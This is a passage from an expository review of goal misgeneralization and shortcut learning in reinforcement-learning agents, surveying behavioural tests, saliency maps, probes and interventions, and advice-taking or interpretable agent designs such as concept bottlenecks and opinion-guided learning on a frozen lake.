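These percentages don't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one kind, the cheese was usually in a corner, so "go to the corner" nearly always worked. In two of the three kinds, the mouse learned the right goal only when about 10% of training levels distinguished that goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

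They also prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels separate the two goals. An agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so it could still average 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

### Which feature wins

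Two similar experiments found opposite tendencies when agents had to choose between colour and shape, so they don't support a general rule for predicting which feature a network will pick. Both used PPO, image-processing networks and mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black rings, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to choose by shape.

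Brown and Young can nevertheless predict much of their agents' behaviour with a simple model in which some features are more salient than others. Training in this model adds the most value to the most salient features of the goal, as in the door example with red coded as 3. It stops once the goal as a whole is valuable enough, so a new shape gains less value if the agent already values the colour from an earlier stage.

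Brown and Young's agents also continued to value features of an earlier goal after training on a new one. If the same holds for advice, an agent that misinterprets advice in the first hour could keep that misinterpretation despite later corrections. But they didn't test human advice, trained each agent only once, and left deep Q-networks to future work.

DQNs may be partly protected from getting worse in situations off their usual path. In *Bad Habits* (2023), a PPO agent got worse in such situations as it settled on one route, because features that didn't matter elsewhere were reliable along that route. A DQN performed optimally both on and off its usual path, since its replay buffer still held experience from many earlier policies. This protection depends on the size of the buffer and probably on the adviser, because someone who always steers the agent along the same route removes the varied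 experience that the DQN needs.

### High accuracy with the wrong rule

Human-style guidance can fail in the same way before the agent starts to learn its task. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 simulated preferences between pairs of robot movements to train a network that predicts reward. The network correctly predicted 93–98% of preferences left out of its training. The researchers then trained agents on the predicted reward and, for comparison, on the true reward.

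| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with predicted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Suppose a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth has a position of 10, and one at the mouth has a position of 0. "Closer to zero is better" and "lower is better" then rank those examples the same way. The network learned something like "lower is better", so it rated a spoon behind the head, at −10, as better than one at the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon there. The unseen preferences didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training examples.

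Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *Spurious Tool Use*, testing each question with and without a feature suspected of influencing the model. They trained a language model to answer factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and maths questions, which don't. In training, each factual question carried a meaningless tag, such as a fake web index number. They then added the tag to maths questions. On a set of school maths problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% without the tag to 40.1% with it. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so checking only the answers would hardly have revealed the change in searching.

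When Yang and colleagues attached tags suggesting programming to the maths questions in training, the model did not learn a shortcut from them. It had improved at the factual questions but made little progress in maths, and it learned a shortcut only for the tool it had learned to use well. An agent that passes a test early in training may therefore need the same test again once it is more capable.

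### Is behavioural testing enough?

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose an agent's shortcuts explicitly. Pictures of what a network responds to can mislead, as with Pong agents that track the wrong object. The team tested DQNs and several other agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most changes made the game easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. This matters because a lower score in a harder game may reflect only the difficulty. Every type of agent did worse overall, while people adapted far better in a study with 128 participants.

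Such tests work on any agent, regardless of its internal workings, and a small number of them can be enough. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes a 2021 proposal by Brown and colleagues for a "driver's test", a small set of questions chosen to verify that an agent shares a person's values. Brown and Young's results give some support to the idea that a few tests can predict the results of many others. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object using some of the pairs, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the other pairs.

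The objection to these tests is that testers must already know which features to separate. Brown and Young knew the features because they had built a world of coloured shapes, and Yang and colleagues had planted the tags themselves, but someone testing the door agent has to think of painting the door. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs to separate and more than a million possible combinations of values. Langosco and colleagues tested "go right" against "go to the wall", but they acknowledge that other goals might also explain the behaviour.

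Inspecting an agent's policy can suggest what to test. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent whose policy was a readable decision tree learned to reach a goal while avoiding lava, but the goal and lava stayed in the same places throughout training. The tree indicated that the agent hadn't learned the general task. The experimenters still needed tests to confirm this, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and lava.

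An automated search can also find revealing situations without anyone having to guess which wrong rule the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and trains the agent on them more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, the agent learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals, whereas ordinary training required about 10%. If no original level separated them, the program could find such levels only if it could create them by editing others. In a maze with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable return was inaccurate.

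The objection shows that broad testing is not enough by itself. A failed test can show that an agent has the wrong rule, but a passed test rules out only the rules that would have produced different behavior in that test. Automated search widens the range of rules that testing can distinguish, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is still correct in the unusual situations the search finds. This assumption may not hold for human advice. For example, if the left door is blue for the first time, only the adviser can say whether the agent should still avoid it.

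## What inspection of the trained networks shows

Inspecting a trained network might suggest which features a behavioural test should separate, or even reveal the rule the agent learned from its adviser. The usual Atari network reduces each screen to 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, and the value of every action is a weighted sum of those numbers. Information can therefore be present in the network's activity but barely affect what the agent does, because the weights on it are small or cancel out.

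### Maps of a network's activity

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped this activity for DQNs that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 numbers for 120,000 game states and reduced them to two with t-SNE, which places states with similar activity close together on a map. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left, and interpreted the clusters by hand.

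In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces above the bricks. In three clusters of states, the agent was digging such a tunnel, and once it entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from a bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states values as high as those with a finished tunnel, so it was grouping screens partly by what happens next.

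The Seaquest map shows how a cluster can mislead. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and earns a large bonus for bringing six divers to the surface. The map separated states with a diver on board from states without one. But the network's value estimates mostly followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach. The agent never collected more than two divers and scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. If an adviser had told this agent to collect divers, the cluster could have been mistaken for evidence that the advice had worked.

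The choice of states matters too. If the blue squares lie along the left wall on every floor, colouring the map by "next to blue" highlights the same points as colouring it by "next to the left wall". Separating the two requires feeding the network floors where the agent can be next to one without being next to the other, as in a behavioural test.

Zahavy and colleagues also used the clusters to build an alarm. They used 100 games to model how the agent moved between clusters in its best and worst games. In 60 new games, the alarm went off once the agent's movement between clusters looked more like that of the worst games. Games without an alarm scored higher on average than the full set, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. Such an alarm could alert an adviser when to step in, but nobody took over in these games, so the figures measure how well the alarm picked out bad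 games, not how much stepping in would have helped.

### Saliency maps and hint pixels

A saliency map measures how much the output depends on each part of the screen. One can calculate this from the network's gradient, as Zahavy and colleagues did, or by altering the screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch at a time. Applied to a DQN, their measure gives each patch the score

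$$S=\tfrac12\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s_{\text{blur}},a)\big]^2$$

where $s_{\text{blur}}$ is the screen with that patch blurred. If blurring the ball lowers an action's value from 5 to 3, the ball scores 2. If blurring the points display lowers the value to 4.8, the display scores 0.02. The score contains no information about why a patch matters, and because of the square, it doesn't even show whether the patch raised or lowered the value.

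Such maps can reveal unexpected influences. Zahavy and colleagues found that their DQNs' value estimates depended on the on-screen score. This might explain why the best Breakout agents of the time stopped at around 450 of 896 points, since the second screen of bricks differs from the first only in the displayed score. The researchers suggested training an agent without those pixels but didn't report doing so.

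Greydanus and colleagues also tested a simple form of guidance by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. The pixels encoded the action a strong expert agent would most likely choose. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's action from screens with these hints, while a control group learned the same task with random hints. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, with strong responses to the hint pixels in the first group.

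They then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 11 students picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy. With the maps, 18 did, and the other 13 chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching a second time.

This success depended on the guidance having its own place on the screen. Guidance that enters through the reward or the replay buffer has no pixels for a saliency map to highlight. It can only change how strongly the network responds to things every agent sees, such as the ball, and the map cannot show whether the adviser or the task caused that response.

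### Checking the explanations

A saliency map shows which pixels influence an agent, but people usually infer a strategy from it, such as "the agent aims at the tunnel". *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but researchers had backed up only three of those with further experiments. Some claims were hardly testable, such as one from Zahavy and colleagues that the Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

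Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They used a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state, so the network received a normal screen instead of a blurred one.

- In Breakout, the tunnel through the bricks was salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be about as salient. But its saliency weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern.
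- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the points display was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the display hardly changed.
- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed more salient than distant ones, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed only weak correlations in both directions. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had practically no effect on saliency.

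None of the three explanations held up as stated. Three cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate for saliency maps, especially since Atrey and colleagues picked explanations of unusual, interesting or popular behaviour. The Breakout test measured the saliency of the tunnel but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may have aimed at some of the shifted tunnels anyway. The Amidar score test is the most informative because it measured both saliency and behaviour. The map correctly showed that the score display mattered, but not how it mattered or how much a false score would harm the agent's play.

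### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a case where a saliency map looked sensible but did not reveal a shortcut. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

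The team noticed this in an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple comparisons. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The agent's readable design also offers a remedy. The team then tested ordinary deep networks in a version of Pong where the opponent is invisible but plays as before, and the networks' scores fell to the level of random play. Most of these networks were trained with PPO, but DQNs had similar drops. Saliency maps for both types of network had highlighted the ball and the two paddles, as one would expect of a competent player.

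The readable agent's tree shows directly that it depends on the opponent. The evidence for the deep networks is their drop in score, some of which could have occurred because a screen with no opponent was unfamiliar. The maps did not show that these agents needed more than the ball.

An agent could still learn the same shortcut under human guidance. An adviser who praises every move towards the ball would also praise nearly every move of an agent that follows the opponent's paddle. EXPAND, the method in which trainers box the important parts of the screen, wouldn't prevent this if the trainer boxed both paddles along with the ball. Comparing saliency maps with human data has a similar weakness, because an agent can respond to the same objects as a person and still use them differently. For example, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*,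 built saliency into the network with little effect on its scores and evaluated the maps on recordings of human play.

### A Q-network with a readable memory

Instead of interpreting an ordinary network afterwards, one can change the network so that its parts are easier to interpret. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, gave a DQN a small memory for each action, with 20 entries. Each entry consists of a key, which is a list of 256 numbers that the network learns, and a return $v_i$ between −25 and 25, which stays fixed. The network also turns the current screen into 256 numbers, $h(s)$, and compares them with each key $k_i^a$ for action $a$:

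$$w_i=\frac{e^{h(s)\cdot k_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot k_j^a}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i v_i$$

If an action had three entries with returns of −10, 0 and 20, and the weights were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its value would be $-1+0+14=13$, which comes mainly from the third entry. A second network, trained to redraw screens from their 256 numbers, turns that entry's key into a picture to show what the entry stands for.

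After ten million frames, this agent outscored Annasamy and Sycara's own double DQN on all eight Atari games they tried. On five, it also outscored published double DQNs trained on 20 times as many frames. Part of the advantage probably came from how the agent explored, since it used a confidence bonus while the double DQN used epsilon-greedy choice.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the picture for "go right, expect 25" had yellow blobs in several places, apparently marking positions where going right had been rewarded. To test whether the pictures explained the agent's choices, Annasamy and Sycara picked actions by comparing the current screen with the pictures instead of with the keys. These actions matched the agent's own in 31% of cases at best, compared with about 11% by chance among nine actions. The pictures therefore contain some information about the agent's decisions but leave most of them unexplained.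 Training the network to produce clearer pictures roughly halved its score.

The blobs suggested what to test. In Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet right next to a path that the agent had taken in training, but the agent passed it by and repeated the familiar moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When they turned the formation upside down, it still shot from the far left and failed. They made these few examples by hand, so the tests don't show how common such failures are. But the results suggest that the network had learned particular positions instead of general relations between Pac-Man, pellets and ghosts. Such a network might store the advice "eat the nearest pellet" as a list of places where the advice had once applied.

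### Probes and interventions

A probe starts with a concept that someone has already defined, whereas the methods so far start with the network's activity and leave people to interpret it. The probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict the concept from the activity. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and it picks the answer with the highest $w_k\cdot g$, where $g$ is the activity. For example, if $g$ is $(1,\,1.5)$ and the weights are $(0,1)$ for "left" and $(1,0)$ for "never", then "left" gets 1.5 and "never" gets 1, so the probe predicts "left".

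A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it, as with the Seaquest divers. An intervention tests whether the network uses it by changing the activity and observing what the agent does. Adding the weights for "never" to the example activity gives $(2,\,1.5)$, and the probe's output switches to "never". If the agent's behaviour changes to match, the network probably uses the concept.

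Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Planning ahead helps because boxes can get permanently stuck, but nobody had built planning into the agent. It uses a three-layer recurrent network, which keeps a memory between moves, and is not a DQN.

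The team guessed that a plan might consist of two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". A probe with only 160 weights predicted both facts from the network's activity at that square. Probes that received the puzzle instead of the activity did far worse. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could solve part of the puzzle on its own, and its success would then not be evidence about the network.

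For the interventions, Bush and colleagues used 400 levels, each with a short and a long solution. In half of the levels, the solutions differ in the agent's path, and in the other half, they differ in one box's route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short solution. They added the "never" weights at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random weights of similar size instead.

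| What the intervention changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. But their success varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets, while the probe weights gave consistent results. The probe result is still much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific and unusual behaviour and then produced it.

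The agent had no adviser, but the same steps could test how an agent has interpreted guidance. Researchers could train one probe for "next to a blue square" and another for "next to the left wall", add each probe's weights to the robot's activity on a dry floor, and see which makes it turn away. The training floors would have to include cases where one feature is present without the other, since otherwise both probes would learn the same weights. As with behavioural tests, someone has to think of the concept before it can be tested. If a linear probe fails, the network might still represent the concept in a more complicated way.

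### Reading a bandit's decision

One can read some of a neural bandit's decision without any of these tools. NeuralUCB calculates the predicted reward and the exploration bonus separately, so one can see when it picked an option to explore despite that option's lower predicted reward. With Thompson sampling, one also needs a record of the random draws.

If the advice is an input feature, one can also switch it off and recalculate the prediction. If an option's predicted reward falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when the input changes from "recommended" to "not recommended", the recommendation accounts for 0.20 of that prediction. In a linear bandit, this effect is the same for every option, but in a neural one it can differ from case to case. The bonus must be recalculated too, because it depends on a gradient that changes with the input.

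A result of zero doesn't prove that the advice had no influence. If an adviser always recommended cheap products, the network might have learned to predict reward from the price. Switching off the recommendation would then change nothing, even though the bandit had learned about cheap products by following the adviser. If the guidance came through the reward or through earlier choices, there is no input to switch off. As with the left door, the predictions alone don't show which feature the network associates with reward.

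Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024), in *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, took an approach that works without opening the reward model. Their dashboard, which is in commercial use, shows what each part of a bandit is worth. The central measure, value gain, is the bandit's average reward minus an estimate of what it would earn without that part:

$$g=v^{\pi}-v^{\bar\pi},\qquad v^{\bar\pi}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\bar\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

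Here $\pi$ is the running bandit, $\bar\pi$ the reduced one, and $a_i$ the option that customer $i$ with features $x_i$ received. Suppose a game shows its original offer to each of four players with probability 0.5. Two of them get it and spend 1 and 3 dollars. Dividing each amount by 0.5 gives 2 and 6 dollars. The other two players count as zero, so the average over all four is 2 dollars, which estimates the spending per player if everyone had got the original offer. If the bandit earned 2.50 dollars per player, its value gain over that offer is 50 cents.

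Maher and colleagues tested the dashboard in 45-minute interviews with three marketing professionals. All three correctly concluded that the bandit was better than the original offer and could identify the weaker options, but none could define the column showing each option's value gain, even after extensive prompting. When asked which customer features were useful, one relied on personal experience of users in different countries instead of the chart. The interviews show that people can draw correct conclusions from a dashboard while misunderstanding one of its main numbers, but three interviews are too few to show how common such problems are.

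Value gain could also measure how much advice helps, by comparing a bandit that receives it with one that doesn't. However, the formula above divides by the probability that the running bandit would choose an option, so it can't evaluate options that an adviser has ruled out completely. NeuralUCB has a similar problem because it always chooses the highest-scoring option, giving every other option a probability of zero. Even where the estimate works, it doesn't show which rule the network learned from the advice.

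### Comparing networks with and without guidance

None of these studies inspects Q-networks that learned the same task from reward with and without an adviser. The hint-pixel experiment comes closest, but both groups of agents learned by copying the same expert.

A direct comparison could use the floor with blue squares, this time with no penalty for stepping on them. Every floor would have two equally short routes to the goal, and the adviser would steer the robot along the one that avoids blue. Both routes would earn the same reward, so a consistent difference between guided and unguided networks in their response to blue must come from the guidance. On most training floors, the blue squares would lie along the left wall, so that the network could also mistakenly learn from the advice to avoid the wall rather than blue.

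One group of DQNs would learn alone and another with this adviser. A third would have an adviser who takes over just as often but picks one of the two routes at random, which separates the effect of the advice's content from the benefit of being led to the goal. Each group would need perhaps 20 networks, because networks trained in the same way also differ by chance. A fourth group could learn from a potential-based bonus with known potentials. After enough training, its values should be close to the optimal values minus those potentials. If an inspection method can't detect that difference, it is unlikely to detect traces of guidance whose form isn't known in advance.

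The experimenters would test all the trained networks on the same new floors, with blue squares both at the wall and away from it. They would train probes for "next to blue" and "next to the left wall", then add each probe's weights to the network's activity and record whether the robot changes its route. They should compare networks with equal returns as well as networks with equal training time, since a network that is better at the task may represent everything more clearly.

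If the probes detect blue equally well in every group, but adding the "blue" weights changes the route only in networks that had the first adviser, then guidance has changed how the network uses colour but not whether it represents colour. If the "wall" weights have this effect instead, the network has learned the wrong feature from the advice. If networks with the real adviser and those with the random one respond alike, these methods have detected no effect of the advice's content, even if both groups learned faster than the robots without an adviser. The experimenters can check what the probes suggest by moving the blue squares to the middle of the room, silencing the adviser and watching which way the robot goes.

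## Agents designed so that the effect of advice can be read

An ordinary Q-network does not store its adviser's contribution separately, so some researchers have designed agents that keep the guidance, or the whole policy, in a form people can read.

### Rules compiled into a network

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, built such an agent long before the DQN. The agent uses Q-learning with a neural network, and a person observing it can give it instructions at any time in a simple programming language. A compiler turns each instruction into new hidden units, and Q-learning then continues to adjust the whole network.

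Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on an earlier version of the work, gives an example from a video game: if an enemy is near in the west and an obstacle is near in the north, move east and then north. The compiler uses techniques from knowledge-based neural networks, which typically represent such a condition with a unit like this:

$$h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4\,\text{enemy}\,+\,4\,\text{obstacle}\,-\,6)}}$$

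Each input is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it isn't. $h$ is 0.88 when both are true, 0.12 when only one is, and 0.002 when neither is. A positive weight from this unit to the value of "move east" raises that value when both conditions hold. For the second move, the network also receives its previous action and the unit's previous activity, which together indicate that the agent is halfway through the plan.

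The earlier version, which Maclin and Shavlik published as *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, tested four sets of advice. Agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one set and trained for another 2,000, while the unadvised agents trained for 3,000. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Survival time (actions) |
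|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Being surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised total reward significantly, but the other columns are better evidence that the content of the advice mattered. Agents with advice on eliminating enemies captured the most enemies, and agents with advice on being surrounded survived longest. A general benefit from having any advice wouldn't produce this pattern. Timing mattered little, since agents that got their advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes ended up with about the same reward.

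Compiled rules have an advantage over rewards and takeovers because the adviser names the feature, which the training data may leave ambiguous. In the wet-floor example, a unit for "if next to blue, turn away" might start with a weight of 4 on blue and 0 on the left wall. As with the two doors, plain gradient descent changes both weights equally if the two features always occur together. The weights might end up at 5 and 1, but the difference stays at 4, so the unit still responds mainly to blue once someone moves the blue squares. The network's other units don't start with these weights, though, and may still learn to respond to the wall.

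When features do vary separately, training can change what a unit means. Suppose obstacles turn out not to matter in the video game, and the enemy unit's weights change from 4 and 4 to 7 and 1, and its bias from −6 to −5. The unit now outputs 0.88 when only an enemy is near, so a programmer who still reads it as "enemy and obstacle" is wrong. Training could also shrink the weight from the unit to "move east" to zero, or other units could cancel the unit's effect.

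This drift also lets Q-learning undo poor advice. If later training couldn't alter the rule, the agent would be easier to interpret but would keep its adviser's mistakes.

In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues use a later design that keeps the advice outside the learned weights. The learner looks for a model that fits both its experience and the advice, with a penalty for departing from the advice that carries less weight as experience accumulates. Suppose the advice is to value passing a ball at least 0.2 above shooting when a defender is close. If the trained model values passing only 0.05 higher in such a state, it falls short of the advice by 0.15. Because the advice remains a separate statement, anyone can repeat this check after training, however much the weights have changed. The check measures only how closely the model agrees with the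 advice, not whether the model is following it.

### Advice that states its uncertainty

Kyanna Dagenais and Istvan David made the agent in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* even easier to read by not using a neural network. The agent has to cross a frozen lake, which is laid out as a grid. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward. Its policy is a table that lists the probability of each of the four moves from each square.

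Before training starts, an adviser rates some of the squares from −2 (a hole, for instance) to 2 (the goal). A program converts each rating into an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$ that the square is good, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. A rating of −2 assigns all of the remaining $1 - u$ to disbelief, a rating of 2 assigns all of it to belief, and a rating of 0 splits it evenly between the two.

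People find it hard to put a number on their own uncertainty, so the program can calculate it from the adviser's distance to the square. On a 4-by-4 lake, an adviser in one corner is at most six moves from any square. A hole three moves away gets an uncertainty of 3/6, or 0.5, so the opinion about it is $b=0$, $d=0.5$ and $u=0.5$.

The program then merges this opinion with the probability $p$ of every move that leads onto the square. The entries in the agent's own table carry no uncertainty, so Dagenais and David's formulas simplify to

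$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-d}{1-b}$$

where $p'$ is the new probability. Before training, each of the four moves has a probability of 0.25, so $p/(1-p)$ is 1/3. The warning halves this to 1/6, which makes $p'$ equal to 1/7, or 0.143. The four probabilities in the row now add up to only 0.893. Dividing by that sum leaves the dangerous move at 0.16 and raises the other three to 0.28. All of this happens before the agent has taken a single step.

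In the formula, a warning with no uncertainty has $d=1$ and lowers the move's probability to zero, so it acts like an action restriction. If the adviser is certain but wrong, an agent that samples its moves from this table will never try the move and discover the error.

Dagenais and David chose opinions over plain probabilities because a probability of 0.5 can mean either "as likely as not" or "I don't know". But their merging rule loses this distinction. A rating of 0 has equal belief and disbelief, so the factor is 1 and the policy stays the same, whether the adviser is completely certain or completely ignorant.

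Other opinions also become indistinguishable. A rating of −1 at an uncertainty of 0.2 has $b=0.2$ and $d=0.6$, so its factor is $0.4/0.8=0.5$, the same as for the hole, and both produce the entry 0.143. Someone who wants to know what the adviser said therefore needs the original list of ratings, even though every number in the policy is visible.

### Results on the frozen lake

The main tests used a 12-by-12 lake, with 10,000 episodes per run and 30 runs per setting. A simulated adviser rated either all the squares or only the holes and the goal, which made up about 20% of them. A person rated about 14 squares (10%) or 7 (5%). The researchers set the uncertainty themselves. The table gives the average number of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, which was 607 without advice.

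| Uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

These are very large effects for so few ratings. One likely reason is that falling into a hole gives a reward of zero. These agents used policy gradient algorithms, and in the basic form of policy gradient, the size of each update is proportional to the return, so an episode that ends in a fall changes nothing. An unadvised agent would then have to cross by luck before it could start learning, as in the chain of 20 choices.

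At an uncertainty of 0.2, the agent did slightly better with 14 ratings from a person than with 144 from the program. Dagenais and David credit human creativity. A simpler explanation may be that the program rated ordinary squares by the number of holes next to them, whether or not those squares led to the goal, while a person could use all 14 ratings on the squares that mattered.

They also tried two advisers who were less certain about squares farther from them. With one at the start and one at the goal, each rating 10% of the squares, the agent succeeded 7,552 times. With the advisers in the other two corners, it succeeded 4,925 times, probably because their advice was weakest around the start and the goal.

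Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain advice helps, but they varied only the weight of the advice, not its accuracy. The program's ratings came from the true map, and the single human adviser also had complete information about it. The experiments therefore show that a small amount of correct advice helps, but they don't test what happens when an uncertain adviser is wrong. The human advisers also appear to have been the researchers, who could learn during the tests which ratings worked.

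The follow-up, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, is about model transformations, the automated edits that engineers make to formal models of a system, such as a software design. Finding a good sequence of edits is similar to finding a route, so the evaluation again used a 12-by-12 frozen lake, with each move programmed as a transformation. The human adviser was one of the paper's authors. Without advice, the agent reached the goal 698 times on average. With advice on 10% of the squares, it reached the goal 9,768 times when the advice was given with full certainty and 1,126 times when the uncertainty was 0.8. In one case the agent did worse with advice than without it, reaching the goal 524 times when the program rated only the holes and the goal, with an uncertainty of 0.8.

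According to the follow-up, the benefit of advice was statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4 but not at 0.6 or above. This can't be right for every kind of advice. At 0.6, the agent with ratings for all squares succeeded 5,094 times on average, compared with 698 for the unadvised agent. Totals must lie between 0 and 10,000, which limits how much the runs can vary, so with 30 runs in each group the t statistic is at least 4.2. About 2 is enough for significance at the 5% level.

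It is unclear whether any of this carries over to deep networks. The lake's policy has 576 entries, and the program can find exactly which ones lead onto a hole. A DQN has no such entries, because all screens share the same weights. Dagenais and David warn that guidance is harder to introduce when a neural network encodes the policy, and that the lack of explainability might make a sound method harder to develop.

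### Concepts and decision trees

A compromise is to let networks do part of the work but make everything pass through quantities that people understand. The concept-bottleneck agents of Delfosse and colleagues, called SCoBots, process a game in stages:

1. An extraction method finds the objects in the last few frames and lists their properties, such as position.
2. A relation extractor calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle.
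3. An action selector picks a move using only these numbers.

The stages can be trained separately, and a person can check the output of each. For the action selector, Delfosse and colleagues point to a 2022 proof by Çağlar Aytekin that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are equivalent to decision trees. But the equivalent tree can be too large to read. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a layer of ten can have up to 1,024 on-off patterns, each of which may need its own branch.

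An adviser can guide such an agent by removing a concept. For example, the Pong agent that watched the opponent's paddle can't do so after the paddle is removed from its list of concepts. This is much more durable than a compiled rule, because later training cannot restore an input that the agent doesn't receive. The removal works only if no remaining concept carries the same information.

VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), starts from a trained DQN and produces a decision tree that imitates it. The program lets the tree play, records which action the DQN would have taken in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. States count in proportion to

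$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

so the tree concentrates on moves that matter. If the DQN's values for two actions are 5.0 and 4.9, the weight is 0.1. If they are 5 and −10, the weight is 15, and a mistake there costs the tree 150 times as much during training.

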